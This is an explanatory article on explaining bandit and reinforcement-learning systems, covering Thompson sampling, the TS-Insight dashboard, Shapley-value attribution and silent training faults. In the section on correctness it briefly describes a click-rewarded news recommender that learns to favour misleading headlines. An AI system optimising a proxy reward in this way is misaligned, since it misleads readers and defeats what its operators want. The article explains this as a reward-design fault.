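# Explainable AI for Bandit and Reinforcement-Learning Systems

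## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the three questions

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that help people understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that make one prediction at a time, such as labeling an image or scoring a loan application. Bandit and reinforcement-learning systems instead make a long series of decisions, using the result of each to change how they make the next. Website operators use these systems to pick advertisements and news stories, and engineers use them to control robots.

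People who build or oversee a bandit or reinforcement-learning system tend to ask whether it is working correctly, why it made a particular choice, and when they can rely on its choices. The answers depend on what the system stores and computes at each step. A bandit algorithm, the simplest case, stores and computes only a few counts and a few random numbers.

### Bandit problems

"One-armed bandit" is an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms. She doesn't know each arm's payout rate and can learn it only by pulling the arm. In the technical sense, an arm is any option an algorithm can choose at each step, and the reward is the number it gets back. If the arms are banner advertisements, the reward might be 1 when a visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

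The algorithm receives a reward only for the arm it chose, so the data don't show whether the visitor would have clicked on a different advertisement. An arm that does badly on two early tries may therefore keep a low estimated reward indefinitely, because the estimate can be corrected only by choosing that arm again. Exploration means choosing an arm that does not currently look best, which yields information about it, while exploitation means choosing the arm that does.

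Regret measures how much reward an algorithm loses by not knowing the best arm in advance. At a single step, it is the true success rate of the best arm minus that of the arm the algorithm chose. Cumulative regret is the sum of these differences over the whole run. Suppose one advertisement would get a click from 70% of visitors and another from 60%. Each showing of the weaker one adds 0.1 to cumulative regret, so a hundred showings lose ten clicks on average. Calculating regret requires the true rates, which the algorithm does not know, so the operator of a live system cannot measure it directly. Researchers instead compute it in simulations or prove mathematical limits on it.

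An algorithm that never explores is called greedy, and it can get stuck choosing a poor arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and gave the algorithm a starting estimate of 0.5 for each. If the weakest arm succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises above 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5, so the greedy algorithm keeps choosing it. Further pulls bring the estimate down towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the algorithm never switches to a better arm.

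A common fix is the ε-greedy method, which picks an arm at random with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise picks the arm that looks best so far. This prevents lock-in, but the method explores an arm that the data have nearly ruled out as often as one it has barely tested.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling directs exploration towards the arms about which the data leave doubt. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments in medical trials. According to Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, it then remained obscure for the rest of the century, while Robbins gave the bandit problem its first definitive formulation in 1952 and Lai and Robbins introduced regret in 1985. Experiments published around 2010 showed that the method performed remarkably well, and its use spread quickly. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google,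 LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used it.

For each arm, the algorithm keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's possible average rewards given the data so far. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is usually a Beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every success rate is equally plausible, so it is a natural starting point, or prior. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow.

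A step of the algorithm then has four parts:

1. Draw. Sample one random value from each arm's posterior. This value is the posterior draw.
2. Choose. Pick the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe. Receive a reward of 1 or 0 for that arm.
4. Update. Add the result to the chosen arm's α or β, and leave the other arms alone.

The draw is a plausible value for the arm's success rate, such as 0.62. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a guess at whether the next try will succeed.

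An example with two arms illustrates all of this. Both arms start from the flat prior. Arm A has since had 7 successes and 3 failures, and arm B has had 1 success and 1 failure.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Posterior | Beta(8,4) | Beta(2,2) |
| Posterior mean | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.131 | 0.224 |
| Selection probability | 72.5% | 27.5% |

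Arm A's mean is 8/12, or 0.667, rather than the raw 7 out of 10, because the flat prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure. Arm B has a lower mean and a much wider curve. A greedy algorithm would choose A here and keep choosing it until A had failed five more times in a row, because A's mean would not drop below 0.5 before then.

The last row gives the selection probability: the chance that the algorithm would choose a given arm in this situation, given its data so far. For arm B it is the chance that B's draw exceeds A's. Suppose first that A's draw is some fixed value x. The density of Beta(2,2) is 6x(1 − x), so the chance that B's draw falls below x is 3x² − 2x³, and the chance that it lands above x is

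1 − 3x² + 2x³.

If A's draw is 0.5, B wins half the time. If A's draw is 0.8, B wins only about 10% of the time. A's draw is itself random, so B's selection probability is the average of this expression over Beta(8,4). That requires two averages. Under Beta(8,4) the mean of x² is (8 × 9)/(12 × 13) = 6/13, and the mean of x³ is (8 × 9 × 10)/(12 × 13 × 14) = 30/91. Therefore

1 − 3(6/13) + 2(30/91) = 25/91 ≈ 0.275.

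The algorithm chooses arm B, which has the worse record, a little more than one time in four. That is also the posterior probability that B is the better arm. Russo and colleagues point out that this holds for Thompson sampling in general, which chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best one, given the data.

Suppose the draws are 0.62 for A and 0.71 for B, so the algorithm chooses B. If the try succeeds, B's posterior becomes Beta(3,2), its mean rises to 0.6 and its selection probability rises to 37/91, about 40.7%. If the try fails, the posterior becomes Beta(2,3), the mean falls to 0.4 and the selection probability falls to 1/7, about 14.3%. One result changes B's selection probability a lot because there is so little data on B. A single try of A would change A's mean much less, to 0.692 after a success or 0.615 after a failure.

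A three-arm example from Russo and colleagues shows how Thompson sampling distinguishes between arms that a greedy algorithm would equally ignore. Two arms have been tried a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes. The third has been tried five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It has effectively stopped choosing the second arm, because that arm's success rate is known well enough to exclude it, but it still tries the third.

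Each step of Thompson sampling is easy to state, and theorists had proved that the method keeps regret low, but Qu and colleagues write that how it balances exploration against exploitation remained a mystery. They rewrite the rule as an optimisation problem in which the algorithm seeks the highest immediate reward at each step, restrained by a term that measures the remaining uncertainty about which arm is better. They also constructed a policy with substantially lower regret in a simulated two-arm problem, so Thompson sampling, though good, is not optimal.

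### Contexts, states and delayed rewards

The advertisement example treats all visitors as interchangeable. A contextual bandit instead receives a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice, and it can learn that different options suit different situations. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built one for the front page of Yahoo. The arms were news articles, the context combined features of the reader and the article, and the reward was a click. On recorded traffic of more than 33 million events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

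Their algorithm estimates how likely this reader is to click on each article, adds a bonus that is larger where the estimate is less certain, and picks the article with the highest total. The bonus leads it to explore articles with uncertain estimates. Methods of this type are called upper confidence bound (UCB) methods. The algorithm draws no random values, so apart from ties, the same reader and the same data always produce the same choice, and the selection probability is 1 for one article and 0 for all the others.

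In both kinds of bandit, a choice affects the immediate reward and what the algorithm learns, but not which visitor arrives next. Reinforcement learning covers the more general case in which actions also change the situation the system will face. In the standard set-up that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent (the system that decides) interacts with an environment (everything it acts upon). At each step the agent is in some state, which in the simplest case is a full description of the current situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

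The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives the common definition, which multiplies the reward one step ahead by a discount γ between 0 and 1, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on, then adds everything up. The value of a state is the average return when the agent starts there and follows its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as a long-run one.

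A delivery robot has a nearly empty battery and one parcel on board. If it delivers the parcel now, it earns a reward of 2, the battery dies and the run ends. If it goes to charge instead, it earns nothing for two steps, one to drive to the charger and one to charge, then delivers a full load on the third step for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from charging is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is more than 2. With a discount factor of 0.4, it is 1.6, so the robot should deliver the single parcel.

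When outcomes depend on chance, the return from a single run can differ from the value, which is the expected return. Suppose another robot occupies the charger half the time, and our robot then runs out of battery and earns nothing. A trip to the charger has a return of either 8.1 or 0, so the expected return of that action is 4.05. If the policy sends the robot to the charger three times out of four and has it deliver immediately the rest of the time, the value of the starting state is 0.75 × 4.05 + 0.25 × 2, or about 3.54, although each run returns 0, 2 or 8.1.

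An observer who watches only the first step sees a robot pass up a reward of 2 for a reward of 0, and nothing in that step explains the choice. The robot makes it because of a possible delivery two steps later, which happens in half of all cases.

Bandits and reinforcement learning are more closely related than the robot example suggests. Qu and colleagues, following work by Gittins in 1979, treat the posteriors as the state. In the two-arm example, the system starts in the state "Beta(8,4) and Beta(2,2)", and a successful try of B moves it to "Beta(8,4) and Beta(3,2)". The benefit of exploration then becomes a kind of delayed reward, because trying the worse-looking arm lowers the expected immediate reward but may lead to better choices later.

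### TS-Insight and its three questions

A tool for explaining a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually examines one input and the model's output for it. It might produce a saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of a chest X-ray where a change would most alter the diagnosis. It might also search for the smallest change to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval. In both cases, the tool explains a single prediction, and the model stays fixed during the analysis.

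Vares, Durant and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Insight*, set out to provide something comparable for Thompson sampling. TS-Insight is an open-source web dashboard from the University of Luxembourg and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. Its designers argue that the random draws make the algorithm opaque in practice, and that the usual charts, such as cumulative regret over time, hide what happens at individual steps. They built the dashboard to answer three questions, and they attach a name to each:

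- Verification: "Is the algorithm working correctly?"
- Explanation: "Why did the algorithm make this specific choice?"
- Reliability: "When was the algorithm's choice outside the certainty region?"

The first two questions would make sense for almost any automated system, but the third is specific to this family of algorithms. Answering it means finding the steps at which the draw behind a choice fell outside the certainty region, a range of success rates that contains a set share (say half) of an arm's posterior probability. This question is much narrower than what a manager usually means when she asks whether she can rely on a system.

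TS-Insight works from a log of a finished run. For the step described earlier, the log would contain the counts 8 and 4 for arm A and 2 and 2 for arm B, the draws 0.62 and 0.71, the choice of B, and the reward. The dashboard uses these records to give each arm a row of up to three plots on a shared time axis. A belief band shows the certainty region at each step, with the draws marked against it. A plot of the evidence counts tracks α and β, so that a developer can compare their changes with the rewards. The selection history, below the evidence counts, is a barcode-like strip with one stroke for each time the algorithm chose the arm, blue for a success and orange for a failure. A separate view, the single-step snapshot, shows the posterior means and draws of all arms side by side for one chosen step.

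The intended users are the developers and researchers who build, tune and debug these algorithms, not the people affected by the algorithms' decisions. *Autodiscover* (Vares, 2025), a master's thesis that describes the dashboard at greater length, lists the faults these users might look for: updates that do not follow the rule, an arm that the algorithm stops trying altogether, or a failure to adapt when conditions change. The thesis also adds a fourth task, diagnosis, which involves working out what the algorithm is doing over time.

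Vares tried the dashboard on paper screening for systematic literature reviews, in which researchers read through thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few studies that bear on their question. AutoDiscover, the system Vares built, decides which paper a human reviewer should look at next by choosing among nine strategies, which are the arms. One picks the paper its model rates most likely to be relevant, another picks the paper for which the model's prediction is least certain, and a third selects papers unlike those already seen. The reward is 1 if the paper is relevant and 0 if it is not. Vares tested the system on SYNERGY, a collection of 26 completed reviews whose relevant papers are already known, and used the dashboard to examine a run on one of them.

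AutoDiscover uses discounted Thompson sampling because a strategy that works well early in a review may stop working once the model has learned more. As Vares and colleagues describe it, the algorithm multiplies all the counts by a factor slightly below 1 before each update, so old evidence gradually fades. With a factor of 0.9, arm A's Beta(8,4) would become Beta(7.2,3.6). The mean stays at 0.667 and the curve widens. If the algorithm has not chosen an arm for a while, the arm's estimate therefore becomes more uncertain and a high draw becomes more likely.

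Nobody has yet measured whether the dashboard helps its users. Vares and colleagues list formal user studies as future work, and Vares outlines one in which participants would complete timed debugging tasks with the dashboard and with simpler aids such as numerical logs. The hypotheses are that the dashboard would help participants find coding errors faster, classify choices as exploration or exploitation more accurately, and notice changes in conditions earlier.

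Vares and colleagues also limit the tool to Thompson sampling and its close variants, excluding contextual bandits and methods such as UCB. The Yahoo news recommender is excluded on both counts. The tool also does not cover the delivery robot, which decides to recharge based on an estimate of future reward, without Beta posteriors or draws that a dashboard could plot.

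## How explaining a sequence of decisions differs from explaining a prediction

Researchers have often tried tools built for single predictions on reinforcement-learning agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, some of which apply methods designed for classifiers. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are inadequate when a system makes a series of related decisions, each of which may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and expected future states. Their overview grew out of a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, whose discussions they recorded in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*.

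### The case for separate methods

A single choice in a sequence of decisions usually has no labelled right answer. A classifier's diagnosis of an X-ray, by contrast, is right or wrong, and labelled images show how often it errs. When Thompson sampling picks the arm with the worse record, the outcome does not show whether the pick was wise. Even experts can struggle to judge a choice. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar cited move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which at first looked like a mistake and was only later seen as the brilliant move that led to victory.

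Second, the effects of a choice arrive later and depend on later choices. The delivery robot's trip to the charger was useful only if the robot then charged and made its delivery. If it wandered off instead, the same action in the same state would earn no reward. Baier and colleagues' main criticism of feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on an output, is that it doesn't account for this. Applied to a policy, feature attribution may show which inputs led to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

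Third, the system gets results only for the actions it chose. A bandit's past choices therefore determine which data it has, whereas a classifier is normally trained on data collected beforehand, which its predictions do not affect. Many explanation methods compare the present case with typical cases, but a bandit's own choices have helped determine what is typical.

Fourth, an online learner changes as it runs. In the two-arm example, a single success raised arm B's selection probability from 27.5% to 40.7%, so an explanation of the choice before that success does not describe how the algorithm chooses after it.

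Fifth, some choices are random by design. Baier and colleagues report that one working group at the seminar distinguished uncertainty in the environment from uncertainty in the algorithm. Because of the second type, an algorithm can recommend different actions for identical inputs if its random numbers differ.

What needs explaining can also vary. Baier and colleagues list the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment. Someone who asks why a delivery robot went to charge might want an explanation of the sequence, in which charging made a full delivery possible. The answer might also lie in the algorithm, whose discount factor gave later rewards enough weight, or in the environment, where the battery could not last through a delivery. Saulières instead divides the field into explanations of a whole policy, a particular sequence and a single action, and notes that researchers have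 not agreed on a classification.

### A frozen policy is an ordinary function

A sceptic can accept all six premises and still deny that new methods are needed. If learning stops, the policy is a function that maps a state to an action or a set of action probabilities. A classifier is a function of the same form, so any method that attributes a classifier's output to its inputs should also work on the policy, one state at a time.

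A contextual bandit is a good test of this objection. Suppose a news recommender chooses between an article on sport and one on politics, and knows only whether the reader follows sport, which half of readers do. Like the Yahoo system, it adds a bonus to each article's estimated click rate, and the bonus is larger when data are scarcer. The sport article has long been on the site, while the politics article is new in week 1. For simplicity, assume the estimates stay the same and only the bonus for the politics article shrinks, from 0.15 to 0.05.

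| Week | Reader | Sport article | Politics article | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows sport | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | Politics |
| 1 | Does not | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | Politics |
| 4 | Follows sport | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | Sport |
| 4 | Does not | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | Politics |

If the operator switches learning off in week 4, the objection is correct. A sport follower gets the sport article with probability 1, compared with an average of 0.5 across all readers, and the reader's interest in sport explains the whole difference. The same explanation will apply to every later sport follower. The choice involves no randomness and does not affect which reader comes next.

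When learning is enabled, the same reader gets the politics article in week 1 and the sport article in week 4. Everyone gets politics in week 1, so the reader's interest makes no difference and attribution to the reader's features gives a score of 0. In week 4 the score is 0.5. Both scores are correct for their week, but neither shows why the recommendation changed.

The sceptic can fix this by counting the algorithm's data record as another input. The choice is then a fixed function of the reader and the record, and an attribution could correctly identify the shortage of data on the politics article as a reason for it. This works for a single step, but attribution needs a set of typical records for comparison. A learner's record only grows and never returns to an earlier state, so an analyst would have to simulate many runs to get that set. The attribution also wouldn't explain why the algorithm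 favours articles with little data, which is to improve later choices.

Freezing the policy helps less with the delivery robot because the robot's actions change its later situation. Attribution could show that the robot went to the charger because its battery reading was low, but it could not show the role of the full load two steps later, which is not among the inputs.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings experimentally in *From Features to Actions*, using agents built on large language models rather than bandits. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On the agents' runs, the same methods showed which broad aspects of behaviour, such as recovering from errors, were associated with success on average, but they did not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Checking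 each run's log against a list of behavioural rules did show this reliably. One fault, losing track of the current state, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

This comparison is weaker evidence against step-by-step attribution than it looks, because the attributions concerned broad aspects of whole runs and so had little chance of locating a faulty step. Chaduvula and colleagues themselves accept that attribution at single steps can be informative if it comes with the actions that were available, the state that shaped the choice, and a way to combine the steps into an account of the run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a related method that ranks the parts of a run, including messages, tool use and memory, by how much they contributed to a given behaviour.

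### Shapley values for reinforcement learning

The most fully developed version of feature attribution for reinforcement learning uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Suppose parties A and B each hold 49 seats in a parliament of 100, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. The parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that gives the coalition its majority gets the credit. Each party does this in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit, despite their very different sizes.

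To explain a model, an analyst treats its input features as the players. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

Here F is the full set of features, |F| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out feature i. The term v(C) is the quantity being explained, such as a predicted price, when only the features in C are available. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds to C. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With two features, the formula reduces to

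φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the quantity's value with all the features and its value with none. Two features that always add the same amount must get equal credit. A feature that never adds anything must get no credit. If a quantity is a weighted sum of two others, its credits must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

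These conditions leave open what v should measure. Earlier researchers often applied SHAP, a popular software package for estimating Shapley values, to an agent's policy or value function without making clear what they were explaining. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined what such scores mean, and they extended the analysis in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). They separate three quantities:

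- For the chosen action, v(C) is the probability of that action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match the current state on the features in C.
- For the predicted value, v(C) is the predicted return, averaged over those same states.
- For the achieved return, v(C) is the return the agent would get on average if it had to act on the features in C alone whenever it was in the current state, while following its normal policy everywhere else.

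Hiding a feature changes the agent's behaviour only in the calculation for the achieved return. In the calculation for the predicted value, the agent behaves as before, but the prediction is made with less information.

### One road sign, three answers

An example from the 2025 paper shows how much the answers can differ. A self-driving car passes road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and reads 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 10, so without discounting the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have given a return of 8, by an equally short route.

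At the first junction, the three quantities are as follows.

| What is known | Probability of turning right | Predicted value | Achieved return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Credit to direction | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Credit to distance | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

With neither feature, the car could be at either junction. It turns right at one and left at the other, so the probability is 0.5, and the predicted value is the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. Direction's credit for the action is therefore ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. Its credit for the predicted value is ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = −0.25, because the sign shows that the car is at the junction farther from its destination. Its credit for the achieved return is 0, because both turns lead to equally short routes.

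At the second junction the sign does affect the return, because a right turn there takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. Without either feature, the car would turn right half the time and average (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Either feature alone raises this average to 9, so the two split the gain of 5 equally and each gets a credit of 2.5.

A feature can also have nonzero credit for the achieved return and zero credit for the predicted value, or the reverse. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted value is always 0 and no square gets any credit for it. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the achieved return, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues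 gives an example of the reverse in a small grid where going north is always best. In one square, the agent's row has a credit of −0.5 for the predicted value and 0 for the achieved return.

Information can even reduce an agent's return. In a simulated taxi task, the destination gets negative credit before the passenger is picked up, because an agent that observes the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination first.

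SHAP scores for a value function explain its estimates of return, so it is a mistake to read them as reasons for the agent's actions. Explaining the return an agent achieves is roughly like explaining a classifier's accuracy, which some methods do by crediting individual features. An analyst can calculate that credit by hiding features and comparing the altered predictions with known labels. For an agent, the analyst must find out what happens when the altered policy runs in the environment.

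### How the credit depends on the policy

In the road-sign example, direction and distance get equal credit for the turn, although the car only follows the arrow. Distance gets credit because the 10-mile sign appears only at the first junction, so knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn. The credit measures how much information a feature gives about the choice, whether or not the car's program uses that feature. If the analyst instead assumes that a car that cannot see the arrow picks a direction at random, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0.

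An alternative method fills in hidden features independently of the visible ones, and here it also gives 0.5 and 0. But it creates signs that the car never meets, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, and a policy's response to an impossible state may mean nothing. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first method and warn that their scores do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. A high score therefore does not establish what in the system produced a choice. Classifiers have this problem too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, lists correlated features and misleading importance scores among the known limits of Shapley values.

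Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the policy helps determine which states the agent visits. The car meets the two signs equally often. If three quarters of the signs it met were like the first, the probability of turning right with neither feature known would be 0.75. Each feature's credit at the first junction would then fall from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the car would behave the same way there.

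An analyst also cannot find out which features matter most to an action by averaging their credits over all visits. Direction gets +0.25 for a right turn at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, which averages to 0. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is 0 for every feature and every policy, because the credits measure departures from the policy's own average.

Exact credits are also hard to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and reaches about 69 billion with 36 features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore trained models to estimate the credits. They also tested whether such estimates can stay accurate as an agent learns, using a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with only 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact credits for comparison.

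In one experiment, the model that explained an agent's predicted values was updated 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for each update to the agent's policy. With 1 or 2 updates, the error in the explanations spiked as the agent's returns rose sharply. With 10 or 50, it stayed fairly low. Extra updates can therefore keep explanations fairly accurate as an agent learns, but they require more computation, and each explanation still describes the current policy without explaining why it changed.

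The data for such explanations often come from earlier versions of the policy. In a separate test, Beechey and Şimşek gave more weight to old records in which the agent took an action its final policy favoured. This reduced the error, but data collected with the final policy still gave more accurate results.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Four of the six differences are matters of degree, because ordinary prediction systems can have them too. For example, a bank that uses a model to approve loans does not know at the time whether a decision is right, and it sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. If it retrains the model every year, last year's explanations may no longer hold. It might also approve a few doubtful applicants at random to learn more about them. A bandit can face all of this at every step, so its explanations go out of date much sooner, but single-prediction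 methods can still be applied to each step. Randomness is the easiest of the four to deal with, because if the log contains the random draws, an explanation method can treat them like any other input.

Explaining a decision in a sequence differs in kind from explaining a prediction such as a diagnosis, whose correctness does not depend on what the model predicts next. The return from driving to the charger depends on what the robot does next, so an explanation limited to the current inputs and action cannot account for it. Explaining a whole sequence or an environment is also a different kind of task, since a single prediction has no later steps and no surroundings that respond to it. Explaining the algorithm is the same kind of task in both cases, because people also ask how a classifier learned.

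Whether a simple bandit counts as sequential decision-making is debatable. Baier and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning group at Dagstuhl counted it if its reward rates drift over time, but not if they stay fixed. The seminar's overall definition more broadly includes any series of related decisions in which earlier ones can influence later ones. This definition suits Thompson sampling better, because the benefit of exploration is delayed even when reward rates are fixed.

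Baier and colleagues concede that a single decision is a trivial case of a sequential one, and add that any single decision can be one action in a larger sequence. For example, the bank's model makes only one prediction at a time, but its refusals may affect who applies next year. Feature attribution can show which details of an application led to a refusal, but not how a year of refusals changes the pool of applicants.

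## What it means for a learning algorithm to work correctly

Vares and colleagues built TS-Insight partly for verification, which they put as the question of whether the algorithm is working correctly. For a system that learns from its own choices, "correctly" has at least four meanings:

- Implementation: the code carries out the algorithm its developers intended.
- Assumptions: what the algorithm takes for granted is true of the problem.
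- Behaviour: what the system has learned to do meets a stated requirement.
- Reward: the number the system tries to maximise expresses what its operators want.

These come apart in practice, and a test of one is often no test of the others.

### Right in one sense, wrong in another

Standard Thompson sampling assumes that each arm's success rate stays the same. Suppose an advertisement has had 700 clicks in 1,000 showings when visitors tire of it, and its true click rate drops from 70% to 30%. The code may still perform every draw and update as specified, but the assumption behind it is no longer true. Because old results count as much as new ones, the posterior mean would take about 1,000 more showings to fall to 0.5 if the algorithm kept showing the advertisement. Discounted Thompson sampling with a discount factor of 0.99 would take about 69.

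Russo and colleagues simulated drifting success rates and found that standard Thompson sampling became less effective over time, while a version that gradually gives old data less weight continued to perform reasonably well. The prior is also an assumption. In another of their simulations, three arms had average success rates of roughly 2%, 1% and 0.5%. A flat prior, which treats a 90% success rate as just as plausible as 1%, led to more regret than priors that matched those averages.

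The delivery robot can behave unacceptably even if its code is correct and its assumptions are sound. Going to the charger has the higher expected return, so a good algorithm will learn to do it every time. Half of the robot's runs will then end with nothing delivered because another robot is charging. If the company requires a delivery in at least 90% of runs, this policy fails even though it maximizes expected return. Formal methods can sometimes prove whether a policy meets such a requirement.

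A learning algorithm can meet a requirement and still have the wrong reward. For example, a news site's recommender might always follow a rule never to show a reader the same article twice. But if its reward is a click and the editors want people to read the articles, it will learn to favour misleading headlines.

Developers use the word "bug" for all these kinds of problems. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) classified real faults from 2,787 GitHub and Stack Exchange items. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) had earlier classified faults from 761 such items, focusing more on mistakes in writing an algorithm from scratch. Thomas and colleagues concentrated on people who use existing libraries, where the algorithm's code may be fine. Their categories include rewards that come too rarely to learn from, badly chosen discount factors, too little training,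 and reward functions that ignore part of what the agent might do. For example, a four-legged robot needs a reward that balances speed against vibration and energy use, and developers find it hard to weight these by hand. The people labelling the faults often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.546, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is a common minimum. The score rose to 0.926 only after they met to discuss the cases.

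### Faulty agents that still learn

A program with a coding error can learn acceptable behaviour. If a bug made an advertising bandit miss one click in ten at random, true click rates of 70% and 60% would look like 63% and 54%, and the algorithm would still settle on the better advertisement. The operator would see clicks rising and have no reason to look for a fault.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) measures how often such errors go unnoticed when they occur between the environment, usually a simulator, and the trainer, the program that collects experience and updates the policy. Gou and Lu trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on four simulated control tasks, which included swinging up a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop. In each faulty run, they corrupted one kind of value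 as it crossed the boundary, for example by replacing an observation with zeros or the current reward with the previous one. The corruption affected a single value in some runs, every value in others, and an intermediate number in the rest.

Developers usually judge training by its learning curve, a plot of return against training time. Gou and Lu set a minimum improvement in return for each task in advance. At most one faulty run in ten fell short of that minimum, except when every value was wrong. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21% of faulty runs. The rest went undetected because returns also vary by chance. On the hopping task, corrupting one value changed the final return by a median of 197 points, but the final returns of fault-free runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) had a standard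 deviation of 259 points.

Testing the finished policies didn't help much either. Gou and Lu ran each of the 1,060 policies for 50 episodes in a clean copy of the environment. Of the 728 runs that had a boundary fault and passed both learning-curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs.

Most of these faults were harmless to the policy but did more damage to the record of the run. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on the pendulum task, while the policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The requirement that the return improve did expose this extreme case, because a log full of zeros never improves. Smaller reward faults changed the logged returns without any such sign. This matters for explanation tools that work from a log, because they can explain only what the log contains.

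The most effective check compared a record of what the environment received and returned at each step with a record of what the trainer sent and received during the same run. It caught all 585 faulty runs on which Gou and Lu tried it, located the first wrong value in each, and added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum task. They acknowledge that the check had to work in principle, because they define a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides. It cannot detect errors in the simulator's physics or the trainer's update rule, because the two records would still match.

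Gou and Lu also found a fault in Gymnasium 1.3, a standard library of reinforcement-learning environments, using a test with a known answer. Each episode in their test environment lasted five steps, with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the return should always have been 15. In one mode, the library dropped the first reward of every episode after an environment's first, and logged a return of 14 and a length of 4. Version 1.4 fixed this.

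Developers who don't know what results a correct implementation should give can compare several implementations of the same algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Three beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. One of the weaker two, from the library Tianshou, still mastered easy games such as Pong, so a developer who tested it only on Pong would not have noticed a problem.

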